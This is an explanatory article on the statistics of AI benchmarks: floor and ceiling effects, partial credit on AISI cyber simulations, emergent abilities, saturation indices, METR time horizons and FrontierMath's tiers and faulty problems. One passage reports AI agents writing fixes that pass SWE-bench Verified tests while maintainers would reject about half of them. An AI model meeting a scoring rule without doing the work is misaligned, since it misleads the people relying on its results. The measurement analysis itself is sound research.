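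A small budget can also be useful. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens when it estimates their time horizons on cyber tasks. It says this limit understates what models can do, but without it the newest models succeed so often that their time horizons can't be calculated. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the limit, and it solved the sixth on every attempt when the limit was removed. The same tasks can therefore be too hard or too easy to compare models usefully, depending on the budget.

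### Partial credit in a 32-step attack

Partial credit can show differences between models that never finish a task. AISI's simulation "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it.

Before Claude Mythos Preview, every model scored zero on full completion. In AISI's first published test of Mythos Preview, it completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, never finished. Even this difference is weak evidence, since Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.21 for three successes in ten against none in ten. The average number of steps completed gives more detail. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16, which is half the attack, despite Opus scoring zero on full completion.

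But the averages can also mislead, because most of the gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 comes from the three runs that Mythos Preview completed. Those runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps in its ten attempts. In the other seven, it averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. A later version of Mythos Preview completed 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed 3 of 10.

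Partial credit can also help show whether a low score comes from too small a token budget. Most of the five models that McFadyen and colleagues compared on this simulation kept completing more steps as the budget grew to 100 million tokens, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had stopped improving. The researchers think it had probably reached the limit of its ability, although different software around the model might have taken it further.

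The main objection to counting steps is that they are not equally difficult, and completing many of them doesn't mean a model can complete the whole attack. Suppose one model has a 95 percent chance of passing each of the 32 steps and stops at its first failure. It will complete about 15 steps on average and finish the whole attack in 19 percent of its attempts. Another model that always passes the first 15 steps but never passes the sixteenth will have almost the same average, even though it never finishes.

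One difficult step can also hide a model's ability on later steps. The first version of Mythos Preview failed AISI's other simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so its failure was little evidence of how well it could handle the control systems. The later version completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts.

Testing the steps separately would avoid that problem, but it wouldn't measure whether a model can combine them. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which describes a benchmark of complete attack scenarios, reports that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to sequence them or recover from their own mistakes.

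For tasks with a short written answer, researchers can measure how close a wrong answer came. Choi and colleagues did this for the Korean Cipher puzzles in NOLLI by comparing the letters in each wrong answer with those in the correct one. Identical texts score 1 on their scale, and unrelated answers score about 0.16. Qwen3.5-9B solved 6 percent of the puzzles and Qwen3.5-27B solved none, which looks like a small difference near the floor. But the smaller model's wrong answers scored 0.90 on average, while the larger model's were about as close to the correct text as unrelated answers would be. (The models ran on different services, which may explain part of the contrast.)

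A score of 0.90 doesn't mean a model has done 90 percent of the work. The researchers checked whether any of the close answers came from one simple mistake, such as shifting every letter by the same amount, and found none that did.

### All-or-nothing and continuous scoring

The choice between exact and partial scoring is central to a dispute about whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Researchers could not predict such an ability by extending the trend from smaller models, because those models' scores stayed flat, close to zero or to the guessing rate.

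Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that some of these jumps come from the scoring. If a model has a probability q of getting each token right, independently of the others, it has a probability q^L of getting a whole L-token answer right. The table shows this probability for a five-token answer as q rises in equal steps.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of an exact answer | Expected number of wrong tokens |
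|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 4 |
| 40% | 1.0% | 3 |
| 60% | 7.8% | 2 |
| 80% | 32.8% | 1 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 |

An improvement in per-token accuracy from 20 to 40 percent is as large as one from 80 to 100 percent. On a test of 50 exact answers, the first improvement would probably go unnoticed, even though the number of wrong tokens falls steadily as accuracy rises.

The evidence matched this account fairly well. When the researchers rescored the GPT-3 models' arithmetic by roughly how many tokens were wrong, the sudden jumps became smooth improvements. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice, which both give full credit or none.

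Other researchers have found jumps that remain under continuous scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that the probability models gave to the right option in multiple-choice exams began to climb only after their general error in predicting text had fallen below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) examined models that had learned addition from different random starting points and found that their results fell into two clusters, even on a continuous measure.

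A smooth measure can also be a poor measure of the task. For a word-unscrambling test, *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that counting token errors barely distinguished easy questions from hard ones and was only weakly related to exact answers. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the dispute over emergence depends partly on what counts as mastering a task. An account number with one wrong digit, for example, is useless for a bank transfer. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

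Researchers can use continuous scores to compare weak models without settling this dispute, but they need evidence that the scores measure lasting differences. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked for such evidence in a common practice. Developers often train small models on different datasets, then train a large model on the dataset that produced the best small one. This works only if the ranking of the small models matches the ranking of the large ones.

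The researchers used models trained on 25 datasets and checked how often two models with 150 million parameters ranked in the same order as the corresponding two with 1 billion. They did this once with each benchmark's normal score and once with bits per byte, which measures how improbable a model finds the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. A model can improve on this measure long before it produces a correct answer.

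| Benchmark | Pairs in the same order, normal score | Pairs in the same order, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 51% | 90% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46% | 77% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 68% | 95% |
| HellaSwag (common-sense completion) | 74% | 95% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 73% | 73% |

With normal scoring, the small models' mathematics results predicted the ranking of the larger models no better than a coin toss. Scoring by bits per byte helped most on tasks like these, which small models can hardly do. It improved the agreement between the small and large models' rankings on 90 percent of the benchmarks, though not on PIQA.

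The researchers' definition, however, uses the same measure to rank both the small and the large models. The 90 percent for MATH therefore shows that the order on bits per byte is stable between the two groups, which is not quite the same as predicting which large model will solve more problems. Calculating bits per byte also requires access to the model's probabilities and a known correct text, so the measure would be hard to apply to a cyber task that a model can complete in many ways.

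Heineman and colleagues also calculated a signal-to-noise ratio for each subject in MMLU, dividing the spread between models by how much a single model's score varied near the end of its training. The 16 subjects with the highest ratios ranked models more consistently than the full exam, by 2.6 percentage points. For weak models, a smaller set of suitable questions can be better than a larger set with many unsuitable ones.

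### Equal scores at the floor

Two scores near zero are always close together, so they can make models of different ability look equal. The three models that NOLLI's language comparison left out, each with an average below 3 percent, are an example.

Eight of the puzzle types are direct translations, with 2,400 puzzles each in English and Korean. EXAONE-3.5 solved 0.5 percent of the English puzzles and 0.4 percent of the Korean ones. Its 0.1-point gap is the smallest among the 12 models compared, but with both scores so close to zero, the gap is not evidence that it is the most evenly bilingual.

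Llama-3.1-8B solved about 55 puzzles (2.3 percent) in English and about 29 (1.2 percent) in Korean. The gap is only 1.1 points, but the model succeeded nearly twice as often in English, and the gap is almost three standard errors if the puzzles are treated as independent. Choi and colleagues treated the two languages as equivalent if the scores were reliably within 10 points of each other. A model that solves under 3 percent in both languages will pass that test however much better it is in one than the other.

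The 3 percent cut-off applies to a model's average over the whole benchmark, so it doesn't remove floor effects from single tasks. In Cryptarithmetic, a puzzle where letters stand for digits, the researchers found a substantial Korean penalty in only three of the 12 models. But Solar-100B, one of the other nine, solved just 3.3 percent in English and 2.3 percent in Korean. Failing every Korean puzzle would have put it only 3.3 points below its English score. A separate cut-off for each task would have left it out of this count.

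### Faulty tasks

One genuine success proves that a task is possible. The first successes on AISI's expert tasks, for example, showed that the earlier zeros weren't caused by every task in the tier being broken. An item that everyone fails may be impossible or broken. To check, benchmark designers can run a known solution through the marking program, or ask experts who haven't seen the answer to solve the item.

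Scores may also help designers decide where to look for faulty questions. Heineman and colleagues took the 20 MMLU subjects in which an earlier review had found errors in at least 5 percent of the questions. Ten of them were also among the 20 subjects with the lowest signal-to-noise ratios. This overlap is suggestive but not strong evidence, because MMLU has only 57 subjects. By chance, about seven would be in both groups on average, and ten or more would be in both about 8 percent of the time. A subject with sound questions can also have a low ratio if the questions are much too hard or too easy for the models.

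### The short-lived floor of Humanity's Last Exam

Every leading model scored close to the floor on Humanity's Last Exam when it appeared. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., January 2025) reported a best score of 8 percent on the full set of questions. Some of that score could have come from guessing, since about a fifth of the exam is multiple choice. If those questions had five options each, random answers would add about 4 percentage points.

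Twenty-two months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 percent with tools. The models in the 2025 paper had no tools. Being able to look things up or run calculations makes the exam easier, so only part of the 66-point rise comes from improvement in the models themselves.

Token budgets probably matter as well. McFadyen and colleagues found the gain without tools, on 100 of the exam's questions, none multiple choice. The review by Zhai and colleagues showed that wrong answer keys had also lowered the early scores.

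These effects overlap, and nobody has measured them all on the same model, so we can't simply subtract them from the 66 points. Their combined effect would have to be very large to account for most of the rise. Anyone who took the 8 percent score in early 2025 as a sign that such questions would stay out of reach for many years was proved wrong within two years.

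## What it means when models reach the top of a benchmark

Once models start to solve a benchmark's tasks, ceiling effects become a bigger problem than floor effects. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam are no longer near the floor, and many older benchmarks can no longer rank the leading models. High scores on those older benchmarks may mean that the models have mastered a skill, or only that the test has no harder tasks.

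### Saturation, stagnation and mastery

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated if researchers can't reliably tell the top models apart by their scores and those scores are close to the highest the benchmark allows in practice. If only the first condition holds, the paper calls the benchmark stagnated.

Suppose the five best models on a test all score between 95 and 96 percent. The test is saturated, because a better model could gain only a few points. If the five scores were between 40 and 41 percent, the test would have stagnated instead. It could become useful again if developers found a new way to train models or gave them new tools, because scores could still rise by almost 60 points.

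When models' scores level off on a benchmark, the models may be stuck, or they may have solved nearly everything solvable. To tell which, researchers need to know the highest achievable score, which can be well below 100 percent if some items are flawed. Akhtar and colleagues give the example of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for models to fix. OpenAI found that, among the tasks models often fail, many have tests that reject working solutions. If scores levelled off at 80 percent on such a benchmark, either explanation could be true.

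Neither definition refers to human performance. Chess programs overtook the best human players long ago, yet a tournament can still rank the programs.

Mastery means that a model can reliably do what the benchmark's designers set out to measure. Scores alone can't establish this, because a model may satisfy the scoring rule without doing the job properly. METR's *Notes* include an example from March 2026, in which recent AI agents wrote fixes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of them.

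A model can rank highly without having mastered the work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of the six, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

### An index of saturation

To measure saturation by degrees, Akhtar and colleagues compare the best score on a leaderboard, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅. They calculate

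R = (s₁ − s₅) / √(s₁(1 − s₁)/√n + s₅(1 − s₅)/√n)

S = exp(−R²)

where n is the number of items. R is the gap between the two models divided by its standard error. S, the saturation index, is 1 if the two scores are identical and approaches 0 as the gap grows. A value of at least 0.7 counts as high saturation and at least 0.9 as very high.

This formula uses √n where the ordinary formula for the standard error uses n. The researchers made the change because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. With n, the largest benchmarks would have tiny standard errors and would almost never count as saturated.

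Using the square root of n in place of n changes the result a great deal. Suppose the best model scores 95 percent on a 400-item test and the fifth best scores 92. The square root of 400 is 20, so the standard error of the gap is √(0.0475/20 + 0.0736/20), or 0.078. R is then 0.03/0.078 = 0.39, and S is 0.86, which is high saturation. With the full 400 items as n, the standard error would be 0.017, R would be 1.72, and S would be only 0.05.

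The value of 0.05 would be misleading, because a gap of 1.72 standard errors is below the usual threshold of 1.96, so an ordinary test would not separate the two models. Comparing the best of five models with the worst also exaggerates the differences between them. If five equally good models took separate 400-item tests, the best would score about 1.6 standard errors above the worst on average, by luck alone. That gap gives an index below 0.1 with the true n and 0.87 with √n.

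On very large benchmarks, however, the square root overcorrects. If two models score 95 and 93.5 percent on 10,000 items, the index is still 0.81, even though the gap is 4.6 ordinary standard errors, which is overwhelming evidence of a difference on that test.

The formula also leaves out the second condition for saturation. The researchers use the best observed score as the ceiling instead of estimating the ceiling separately, so the best model is at the ceiling by definition. Scores of 20 and 19 percent on 400 items give an index of 0.99. Even a floor effect can look like saturation, since scores of 1 and 0 percent give an index of 0.82. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that models can cluster at a low level without having solved the task, but their counts of saturated benchmarks may include some stagnated ones.

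### Which benchmarks saturate

The researchers calculated the index for 60 text-only benchmarks, most of which large AI developers use regularly. Twenty-nine of the 60 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation.

The ranking of benchmarks by saturation is more reliable than the count of saturated benchmarks. When the researchers used the true n instead of √n, the new ranking had a 0.92 correlation with the old one, but only 11 of the 60 benchmarks kept the same label on a five-level scale from "very low" to "very high". The claim that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated therefore depends partly on the choice of √n.

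Designers often keep test questions secret so that models can't train on them. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and concluded that secrecy alone does not prevent it. The evidence is weak because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, the true rate for private benchmarks could be anywhere from 7 to 93 percent.

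Older benchmarks seem somewhat more likely to be saturated. Among benchmarks released within the past two years, 43 percent were saturated, compared with 55 percent of those more than five years old. The average index rose from 0.51 to 0.60. This trend is not statistically significant on its own, but in a regression that also included size, language, format and several other properties, age and the number of items had the most consistent effects. With so many properties and only 60 benchmarks, some of the apparent effects could be due to chance.

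Part of the link between size and saturation comes from how the index is calculated. The table gives the index for the same two scores, 95 and 92 percent, on benchmarks of different sizes.

| Items | Index with √n | Index with the true n |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| 400 | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| 2,500 | 0.69 | below 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 0.48 | below 0.001 |

Larger benchmarks would therefore look less saturated even if size had no effect on the models' scores. More items do help to separate models, because they reduce the standard error, but the 60 benchmarks are not independent evidence of this.

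Benchmarks written or selected by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. For example, ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, remained unsaturated despite years of use. Involving experts is a more promising lead for designers than keeping test questions secret, but experts may simply write harder questions, and crowdsourced benchmarks tend to be older.

Age also complicates other comparisons. English-only benchmarks were saturated more often than multilingual ones, but they were also 16 months older on average. The 40 benchmarks with documented flaws, such as wrong answers or leaked questions, were more saturated than the other 20, but they were nearly two years older. Multiple-choice benchmarks and those that require a written answer were similar in both age and saturation.

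### Time horizons as continuous tiers

Fixed tiers sort tasks into a few groups. METR instead places each task on a scale according to how long it takes humans to complete, so it needs no boundaries between tiers. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method, which has since become one of the best-known measures of AI progress.

METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks, most of which involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, or an expert's estimate if no usable times exist. The model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

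p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50 percent time horizon and β is the steepness of its curve. This is close to the two-parameter model of item response theory, with log h as ability and log t as difficulty. The main difference is that β describes the model instead of the item.

Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours in March 2026. Its 80 percent horizon was only about 70 minutes, which implies a β of roughly 0.6. On that curve, it would still have a 40 percent chance of success on a 24-hour task. Even at the 50 percent horizon, a model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, always solved about a third of the tasks that were 90 minutes to three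 hours long, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The scale has no upper limit, but the tasks only go up to a certain length. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The additional long tasks made the estimates more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the 95 percent interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

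This improvement did not last long. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, and none takes more than 30. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon and attributes its width to the test being nearly saturated. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March considered that much too low.

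METR then estimated the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The upper end is below that of Opus 4.6, although Mythos Preview is the stronger model, which suggests that the data barely constrain the upper ends. When METR added Mythos Preview to its results on 8 May 2026, 14 weeks after introducing the expanded task set, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks.

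### How much the estimates depend on the method

In a March 2026 note, METR examined how much its results depended on choices in the analysis. It had just corrected a mistake that had made the fitted curves too shallow, and the correction lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent. The note focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, then the model closest to the limit of the test. The table shows how its horizon changes under other assumptions.

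| Analysis | 50 percent horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 12 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as solved | 9 hours |
| One steepness shared by all models | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Correction for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, with the correction for task lengths | 5 hours 20 minutes |

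In the second row, a better record on easy tasks surprisingly lowers the horizon by a quarter. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, which would be almost impossible under a steep curve, so the fitted curve is shallower and crosses 50 percent at a longer task length. Results on many very long tasks would constrain the curve, but the test has few.

The fifth row shows how much a few tasks can matter. Most of the tasks are secret, but leaving out the roughly 15 percent that are public cuts Opus 4.6's horizon by 40 percent. On four public tasks in research engineering, Opus 4.6 had success rates of 86 to 100 percent, compared with 0 to 50 percent for Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are genuine.

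Task lengths are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80 percent of single human attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of expert guesses are within a factor of four. Because these estimates are noisy, the longest ones are likely to be too high, which inflates the time horizons of the strongest models. METR couldn't rule out any correction from no reduction to a 60 percent reduction in those horizons.

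All the horizons in the table fall within the published interval, though the last one only barely. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of statistical method. The interval reflects chance in which tasks were included, but resampling the existing tasks can't show how a model would do on tasks longer than any of them.

In a later analysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) fitted a flexible curve to the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes, but it increased fairly steadily outside that range. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

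ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty about human task times through to the final results. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, whereas METR's correction for noise lowered them. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, so the trend is better established than any single model's horizon.

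Even the trend depends somewhat on the tasks. When METR expanded its task set, the estimated doubling time for models' time horizons since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. The time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. The models were the same, so most of the change came from the new and revised tasks.

### The same limit in cyber tests

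The AI Security Institute has had the same problem with a separate set of cyber tasks. It reports a model's 80 percent horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, this was 16 minutes.

The longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did almost as well, even with AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens. Such results give a lower bound on a model's horizon but hardly any upper bound. If a model solved every task, the curve's fit would keep improving as h increased, so h would have no finite estimate. A perfect score causes the same problem in item response theory.

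AISI keeps the token limit mainly so that results from different years are comparable, but the limit also means the newest models still fail enough tasks for their horizons to be calculated. A horizon measured this way can show progress under fixed conditions, but it isn't an estimate of the most a model can do.

It is also hard to tell whether progress has sped up. In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. Leaving out any single model would have kept the second estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI couldn't say whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend, and more long tasks would have made it easier to judge how far the two models exceeded the earlier trends.

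### Low scores as upper limits on ability

Benchmarks have another use besides ranking models. AI developers and governments also want to know whether a model is too weak to do something dangerous, such as attacking a company's network without human help. A low score can support that conclusion in three steps:

1. Any model with the dangerous ability could do certain easier tasks.
2. This model fails those tasks, even with plenty of tokens and good software around it.
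3. So this model lacks the dangerous ability.

Critics can dispute the first step if the tasks differ too much from the dangerous activity they stand in for, and the second if the testers didn't draw out the model's best performance. But when models pass the tasks, the argument no longer applies. Passing doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, because the tasks are easier than the dangerous activity, but it leaves decision-makers without a reason to be confident that the model is safe.

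The evidence can be thin even before that point. If a model failed all five of METR's tasks of 16 hours or more, its true success rate on such tasks could still be as high as 45 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Failing all 31 tasks of eight hours or more would lower that limit to about 9 percent. A benchmark therefore needs many hard tasks to support a claim that a model can't do something.

The tests Anthropic had used to rule out a certain level of research ability in earlier models were no longer hard enough for Claude Opus 4.6. So it asked 16 of its own researchers whether the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher working remotely, and they said no. These researchers use the model every day, so their answers are relevant evidence, but outsiders have good reason to want more than a company's survey of its own staff.

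Another substitute is to let outsiders examine a company from within. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. METR had access to confidential information and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, which made the assessment harder for readers to check than a benchmark score.

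The problem is pressing in cybersecurity. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, published by Axios in July 2026, reports that US agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for testing leading models. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that its agents, helped by extra training and human expertise, had overtaken every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. He also said that testers were still very far from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. Armadin sells tests of this kind, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but AISI's results on its longest tasks suggest the same.

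### When saturation is a success

A benchmark can saturate because models have learned to do what it tests, in which case the benchmark may not need fixing. Akhtar and colleagues regard saturation as neutral in itself. If a benchmark is a valid test of a clearly defined skill, scores near the ceiling are evidence of real progress. A hospital that needs software to transcribe dictated notes may not care which of five excellent models is best, and can choose the cheapest.

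Researchers need different additional evidence to show mastery than to rank models. A perfect score on 100 items is compatible with a failure rate of up to 3 percent, which might be far too high for medical notes. A model that succeeds 99.9 percent of the time makes a tenth as many mistakes as one that succeeds 99 percent of the time, but a 100-item test can barely distinguish them. Testers need many more items of the same difficulty to measure such small failure rates. Harder items would help rank the models but wouldn't show how often each model fails at the ordinary task.

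METR doesn't report a 99 percent time horizon, partly because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

Mastery in one field is also weak evidence of mastery in others. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) reports that models' horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. A saturated software benchmark is no evidence that models have caught up in such areas.

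### The cost of harder tasks

Developers can add hard tasks to a benchmark that lacks them, but each new level takes more work than the last. Having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work for one person. The total would probably be higher because some attempts would fail. METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 existing tasks of eight hours or more, and had to rely on estimates for the rest.

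Long tasks are also difficult to design. METR wants each one to be a single piece of work that is hard to split into independent parts, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. Much of the work that takes a person several weeks depends on colleagues, earlier decisions and changing goals. Removing these makes a task easier to score but less like the job it represents.

In November 2026, METR released a harder set of tests that includes far longer tasks than the old set. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results that bear on whether AI can speed up AI research, and its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working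 week, and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The longer tasks have therefore raised the limit of measurement, and at that rate horizons would grow another tenfold in about a year.

The new tests also include work that requires judgement and has no answer key. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. The researchers considered none of these evaluations useful, although they rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

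Tasks like these leave the strongest models room to improve, but experts have to grade the results by hand and may disagree. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that trends on this kind of work will remain hard to establish.

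## How the number, spread and weight of tasks can distort tier results

Hard tasks take so much work to write and check that a benchmark's hardest tier is often its smallest, as in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of original mathematics problems. When a tier has few tasks, chance and faulty questions have a large effect on its score. The overall ranking of models also depends on how much weight each tier gets and whether some levels of difficulty have no tasks.

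### The four tiers of FrontierMath

Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024 with 300 problems in three tiers, written with the help of more than 60 mathematicians. The Chinese news story *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (量子位, 2026) compares Tier 1 in difficulty to hard undergraduate and olympiad problems, Tier 2 to advanced graduate courses, and Tier 3 to the exploratory research of a new doctoral student. At release, the leading models solved less than 2 percent of the problems.

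In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, with 50 problems. Most of the writers were professors and postdoctoral researchers, who each spent several weeks on a small research project and condensed the result into a question whose answer a program can check. The best score at launch was about 5 percent.

Epoch AI revised the whole benchmark in June 2026. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Tiers 1–3 now have 295 problems, of which 10 are public, and Tier 4 has 43, of which two are public. Scores normally cover only the private problems, which number 285 in Tiers 1–3 and 41 in Tier 4.

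Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50 percent on Tiers 1–3 and 38 percent on Tier 4 of the original version of FrontierMath. The table gives Tier 4 scores for several models. The scores on the revised version come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which lists each model's best result at any effort setting.

| Model | Version of Tier 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|
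| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Original | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Revised | 73.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Revised | 83.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Revised | 87.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Revised | 97.6% |

GPT-6 Astra's score corresponds to 40 of the 41 problems. By 12 September 2026, 14 months after Tier 4 launched, models had solved every problem in it at least once, and Epoch AI called the tier saturated.

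### How much 41 problems can measure

Each private Tier 4 problem is worth 2.4 percentage points. 量子位 reports a score of 90.2 percent for Claude Fable 5, while OpenAI reports 87.8 percent, a difference of one problem.

A model that solves half of the 41 Tier 4 problems has a standard error of √(0.25/41), or 7.8 percentage points. On the 285 private problems in Tiers 1–3, the standard error at 50 percent is 3.0 points. If two models score around 50 percent on Tier 4 and their results are independent, one has to lead by about nine problems for the gap to reach 1.96 times its standard error. Halving the Tier 4 standard error would take 164 problems, each of which might take a mathematician several weeks.

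The tier is no better at separating the leading models now that they score near the top. GPT-6 Astra solved 40 problems and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 36. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.20 for that difference. The lowest p-value a paired test could give is 0.125, if Astra solved every problem that Fable did.

In an early comparison of three models on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's record by one problem. Epoch AI noted that the lead was not statistically significant. It ran GPT-5 Pro twice, once through the website and once with its own software. The model solved six problems each time, but only four were the same in both runs.

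Small tiers also make it hard to check for unfair advantages. OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath and has 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, along with their solutions. Epoch AI holds out the other 20. If this access had helped OpenAI's models, they should have done better on the 28 than on the other 20.

| Model | Problems OpenAI had (28) | Held-out problems (20) | p-value, Fisher's exact test |
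|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 5 (18%) | 10 (50%) | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 7 (25%) | 11 (55%) | 0.07 |

Both models did better on the problems OpenAI had not seen. The counts for GPT-5.2 Pro come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI reports that the difference is not significant for GPT-5.4 Pro. The two rows are not independent evidence of a real difference, because the models are closely related and were tested on the same problems.

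The most likely explanation is that the held-out problems are somewhat easier. But easier problems could hide an advantage, so the comparison can't rule one out either. A better check would include models from other companies. If Claude and Gemini showed the same 30-point difference, the problems would almost certainly be the cause.

On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 percent of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42 percent of the rest, a difference that also isn't significant. On the held-out problems alone, it scored higher on Tier 4 (55 percent) than on Tiers 1–3 (42 percent), although Tier 4 is meant to be harder. With only 20 and 53 held-out problems, respectively, that gap is about one standard error.

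### Errors in 42 percent of the problems

The June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42 percent of FrontierMath's problems. OpenAI had found more mistakes than expected while testing its models. Epoch AI then used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to look for suspect problems, and mathematicians checked each one. Epoch AI lists the changes.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems before the revision | 300 | 50 |
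| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% |
| Share removed | 2% | 14% |

Errors were about equally common in both parts, but Epoch AI had to drop a far larger share of Tier 4. Epoch AI's original quality control had suggested a much lower error rate. In second reviews of a random sample, about one problem in 20 needed correction.

Faulty items do most harm in a hard tier, partly because they are difficult to find there. Suppose that 10 percent of the items in an easy tier and a hard tier have wrong answer keys, so correct answers to them are marked wrong. A model solves 95 percent of the sound items in the easy tier and 10 percent of those in the hard tier. In the easy tier, 69 percent of its recorded failures are on faulty items, so a designer who rechecks the failures will quickly find the mistakes. In the hard tier, only 11 percent are, so the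 mistakes are harder to find among the many failures on sound items.

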